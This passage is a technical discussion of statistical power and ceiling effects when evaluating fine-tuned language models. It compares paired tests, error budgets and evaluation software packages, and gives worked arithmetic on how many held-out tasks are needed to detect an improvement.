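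A t-test on the 40 task averages would give a p-value of about 0.02 for five small improvements and no losses (our arithmetic). But 35 of the 40 differences would be exactly zero, which is far from the bell curve that the t-test assumes. The five improvements would also be significant under the mid-p test, at 0.031, if the team had chosen that test in advance. If all the failures were on one task, neither test would give a result close to significance.

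How the failures are spread across tasks affects what the team should do next, though not the verdict. If every answer had the same 2.5 percent chance of failing, five failures would occur on five different tasks 81 percent of the time, and all on one task about once in 60 million. Five failures on one task are therefore strong evidence that the model consistently gets that task wrong. More answers to the same tasks would only confirm this, so the team needs more tasks.

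Five scattered failures could come from a model that is slightly unreliable on every task. If so, drawing 20 answers per task instead of five would produce at least one failure on about 16 of the 40 tasks, and the same set could then show a gain.

For a training method that repairs half of the failed tasks and breaks none, the table gives an error budget of 15. If the team kept K at five, it would have to write about 120 tasks on average to reach that budget when one task in eight fails, and about 600 when one in 40 fails.

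### Why a fixed cut-off misleads

A simpler check would be to reject any held-out set on which the baseline scores above some limit, such as 90 percent. The trouble is that a percentage leaves out the number of tasks. At a baseline of 95 percent, a set of 2,000 tasks contains 100 failures and a set of 40 contains two. The table applies a 90 percent limit to these and three other sets of pass/fail tasks, with one answer per task (our own arithmetic):

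| Baseline | Tasks | Failures | Verdict of the 90 percent limit | Best p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,000 | 100 | Reject | Below 0.000001 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 20 | Reject | 0.000002 |
| 95% | 40 | 2 | Reject | 0.5 |
| 85% | 20 | 3 | Accept | 0.25 |
| 80% | 25 | 5 | Accept | 0.0625 |

The limit gives the wrong result for four of the five sets. It excludes the two large sets, which have plenty of failures, and allows the two small ones, where even a perfect model could not produce a significant result.

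On the first set, if tuning broke nothing, it would need to repair only about 8 of the 100 failures to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Assuming that it breaks nothing is optimistic. If it broke 19 of the 1,900 tasks that the baseline passed (1 percent), it would need to repair 35 of the 100 failures, which is still a realistic goal.

A limit on the baseline is still useful because it leaves room for an improvement large enough to matter. The set of 2,000 tasks with a 99 percent baseline could prove a gain, but only of up to one percentage point. A team can reasonably use both the limit, to check how large a gain is possible, and the error budget, to check whether a gain that size could be detected.

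The 15 percent convention for health questionnaires is also a fixed cut-off, regardless of the number of respondents. A team with five answers per task could try to apply it by treating each task as a respondent with a score from 0 to 5.

This convention would flag far too many sets. If the baseline has the same chance of passing every task, more than 15 percent of the tasks get the top score once that chance exceeds about 68 percent. At that point, about 85 of 100 tasks would still have at least one failure (our own arithmetic). The convention was designed to check whether a questionnaire can distinguish between people, which doesn't apply when evaluating a single model.

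### What the available software computes

Several small packages now offer statistics for language model evaluations, which often lack them. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that only 16 percent of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes the usual practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and calling the higher-scoring model better. The package presented there provides paired tests, power analysis and corrections for related tasks and multiple comparisons.

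Kotawala published the **llm-power** package alongside the resolution ratio. It calculates the number of tasks needed to detect a given difference, using either two pass rates and a correlation or counts of gains and losses. None of the seven functions Kotawala lists checks whether the baseline fails enough tasks. The figures Kotawala wants every leaderboard to publish include the observed gap and the minimum detectable effect, but not the number of errors.

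A team can still use the package for a rough check by entering the baseline's failures as hypothetical gains, with zero losses. For the honesty set, with five failures in 100 tasks, the formula gives a required size of about 150 tasks, so the set is too small. Sethi argues that a general power calculation cannot detect the problem because it contains no information about which tasks a treatment can change. That seems slightly too strong, since a team will see the problem if it thinks to enter a perfect score for the tuned model.

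**abeval** is a command-line tool that compares two files of results and plans sample sizes. Its documentation describes an exact McNemar test, a permutation test on the task differences, and a power calculation, but no check of the error budget. We calculate from the documented formula that, with 100 tasks, a baseline of 95 percent, and a hoped-for gain of 3 points, *abeval* would report a detectable difference of 5.4 points. No model could achieve that difference, because the headroom is only 5 points.

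The default setting in *abeval* is also a problem near the ceiling because it assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' verdicts. Kotawala's formula puts the highest possible correlation for pass rates of 95 and 99 percent at 0.44, which occurs when there are no losses. *abeval*'s sample-size formula gives 176 tasks with a correlation of 0.5 and 189 with 0.44, while the exact test needs about 197 (our own arithmetic). The error is small here, but it makes the design look better than it can be. The *abeval* documentation rightly advises using the tool's simulation instead of the formula when pass rates are near 0 or 1.

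Arawjo's **evalstats** package analyses finished results. For pass/fail scores, it uses a Bayesian comparison and McNemar's test, and with three or more runs per task it separates the variation between runs from the variation between tasks. According to its documentation, items near the ceiling "inflate scores without adding signal", but in version 0.2.0, flagging tasks that every model passes is only listed as a future idea.

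The *paired-eval* package comes closest to an error-budget check. It reports how many tasks are informative, excluding those that both systems always passed or both always failed, and flags any system with a perfect score as having no headroom. It also labels a non-significant result "uninformative" if there were too few tasks, "powerless" if too few verdicts changed, or a "bounded null" if the data rule out an effect of a stated size.

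These reports need results from both systems, so a team can't use them before training its model. But the package also has functions named `p_floor` and `min_units_for_alpha`. Judging by their names, the first gives the lowest p-value that a given number of tasks can reach, and the second gives the number of tasks needed for a given significance level. If so, a team could use them with the baseline's error budget before training.

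The package's demonstration shows why it matters whether a test treats attempts or tasks as the unit. Two systems attempt four tasks four times each. Both always pass two of the tasks, and on the other two, one system wins all eight attempts. The test on single attempts gives a p-value of 0.0078, and *paired-eval* prints the verdict "significant". The test on tasks gives 0.506, because with only two informative tasks the p-value cannot go below 0.5. A team should use the task-level p-value and ignore the printed verdict.

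*paired-eval* also has a tool for screening tasks, which by default drops any task that a system passes more than 90 percent of the time. The stated reason is that nobody can screen such tasks reliably with a practical number of runs. Because this cut-off applies to single tasks, it avoids some of the problems of a limit on the whole set. But if a model passes every task 95 percent of the time, accurate screening would drop them all, even though enough answers on those tasks could show an improvement.

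Three other packages address related problems. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González) presents sk-power, which simulates evaluations and estimates the minimum detectable effect. *evalpower* tests whether one model's result on one task is repeatable, which is relevant to whether the baseline's failures are stable. *evalconfidence* adds paired comparisons and power analysis to the results of existing frameworks.

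One of those frameworks is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. Such frameworks run the evaluation, including its prompts, tools and graders, and produce a score for each sample. The procedure above needs only those scores, so a team that uses Inspect can export them and run the check in its own script.

### Calculators that give half the required sample

A team that has only a general sample-size calculator may be tempted by a shortcut. It asks the calculator for the number of tasks in an unpaired comparison, then multiplies by 1 minus the correlation between the two models to account for pairing. Kotawala tried this with five formulas and programs for pass rates of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3:

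| Formula or program | Reported output | Output × 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's 1988 formula | 736 | 515 |
| G\*Power 3.1 | 736 | 515 |
| R's pwr | 736 | 515 |
| statsmodels | 1,471 | 1,030 |
| llm-power | 1,028 (already paired) | – |

The correct number is 1,028, so three of the five give half of what the team needs. We calculate that a design with 515 tasks would have about 51 percent power instead of 80.

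The factor of two arises because the difference between two scores contains the chance variation of both models, and the adjustment for pairing applies to the sum of their variances. An output of 736 covers the variation of only one model. Kotawala stresses that the mistake is the user's, not the calculators', and doesn't claim that published studies have made it.

Readers may not get 736 from these programs. By our calculation, 736 is the number needed to compare one model with a fixed pass rate of 60 percent. A standard calculation for two independent groups gives about 1,470 per group, which is the statsmodels figure, and the shortcut works with that number. Before relying on a calculator, a team can enter 65 and 60 percent to see which number it gives.

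Near the ceiling, even the better version of the shortcut gives too few tasks. For an improvement from 95 to 99 percent in which no task goes from pass to fail, the paired formula gives 189 tasks. The shortcut gives 70 in its worse version and 140 in its better one, because these calculators measure the difference on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent (our own arithmetic). With 70 tasks, the exact test would detect the improvement only 6 percent of the time.

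### OpenAI's advice on reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model produces several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* tells developers to run an evaluation first. It says this kind of training will not be useful if the model scores at the absolute minimum or maximum.

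This check tests whether the model can learn from the grader's scores, not whether a ceiling effect would hide the improvement afterwards. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* explains that if every answer gets the minimum score, or every answer gets the maximum, the grader cannot distinguish better answers from worse ones, so there is no signal to learn from. If the scores fall anywhere between these extremes, the guide considers the data sufficient.

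A baseline of 95 percent meets this condition. If the model has a 95 percent chance of passing each prompt and produces eight answers to it, about a third of the prompts will have both passing and failing answers (our own arithmetic). Training can then proceed and may well succeed, but if the team evaluates the result on 100 held-out tasks and the baseline failed only five of them, the team cannot confirm the success with the exact test.

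An average score can also hide the lack of a training signal. Many reinforcement methods learn by comparing answers to the same prompt. If the model averages 95 percent because it always passes 95 percent of the prompts and always fails the rest, all answers to a given prompt get the same score, and these methods would learn nothing. The per-task pass rates from step 2 of the procedure also show this, if the training prompts resemble the held-out tasks.

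Conversely, a baseline might pass on every prompt in a small held-out set, leaving no room to measure a gain, but still fail on harder training prompts that it could learn from.

OpenAI's platform accepts at most 1,000 test examples. With one answer per example, a perfect tuned model has an 80 percent chance of a significant result only if the baseline fails about eight of them. By our own arithmetic, the largest permitted test set is therefore too small to provide that chance when the baseline scores above roughly 99.2 percent.

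OpenAI's *Graders* says the company is phasing out its grading tools and the evaluation and fine-tuning services that use them. By mid-2026, OpenAI had closed the fine-tuning platform to new users, though existing users could still create training jobs "for the coming months". Models that customers have already tuned will remain available until OpenAI withdraws their base models. The advice about extreme scores still applies to reinforcement training on other platforms, because it follows from how the method learns.

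### Limits of the check

A small pilot gives a poor estimate of how many tasks the baseline will fail. If a team pilots 20 tasks and sees one failure, it might expect ten failures in a full set of 200. But the exact 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from 0.1 to 25 percent, so the full set might contain almost no failures or as many as 50. A pilot with no failures doesn't prove that the baseline is at ceiling, since a baseline that fails one task in ten will pass 20 in a row 12 percent of the time, by our own calculation.

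Jarmak recommends using a pilot to estimate how large an evaluation should be, then adding a margin, and cites advice to use at least 20 pilot runs. The team should also repeat the check on the full set before training, because it can then count the failures instead of predicting them.

Even on the full set, the number of tasks with failures changes from run to run. In the 40-task example, a baseline with a 97.5 percent chance of passing on each answer would have failures on six or more tasks in about a third of its runs (our calculation). A team that disliked the result could rerun the baseline until six tasks had failures, but some of the later gain would then be regression to the mean. The plan should therefore state how many answers the team will draw, and the team should count all of them.

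Grading errors can make a held-out set seem able to show an improvement when it can't. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 1 percent of good answers at random and the team draws 20 answers per task. On 40 tasks, a perfectly honest baseline would then show failures on about seven (our own arithmetic). The best possible p-value would seem to be about 0.016, but no tuned model could reach it, because the grader would make the same kind of mistake on its answers too. Somebody should therefore read the failures before counting them.

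A team may still keep a flagged set to test for harm, but finding no losses on so few tasks is weak evidence that tuning does no harm. If none of the 40 tasks in the example gets worse, tuning could still worsen up to 7 percent of such tasks, at 95 percent confidence. Sethi used the same kind of bound for an earlier experiment, in which a controller changed no outcome on 26 distinct household tasks, and reported an upper limit of 10.9 percentage points. The team should state in its plan that the set is for testing harm, and choose the margin for harm before training.
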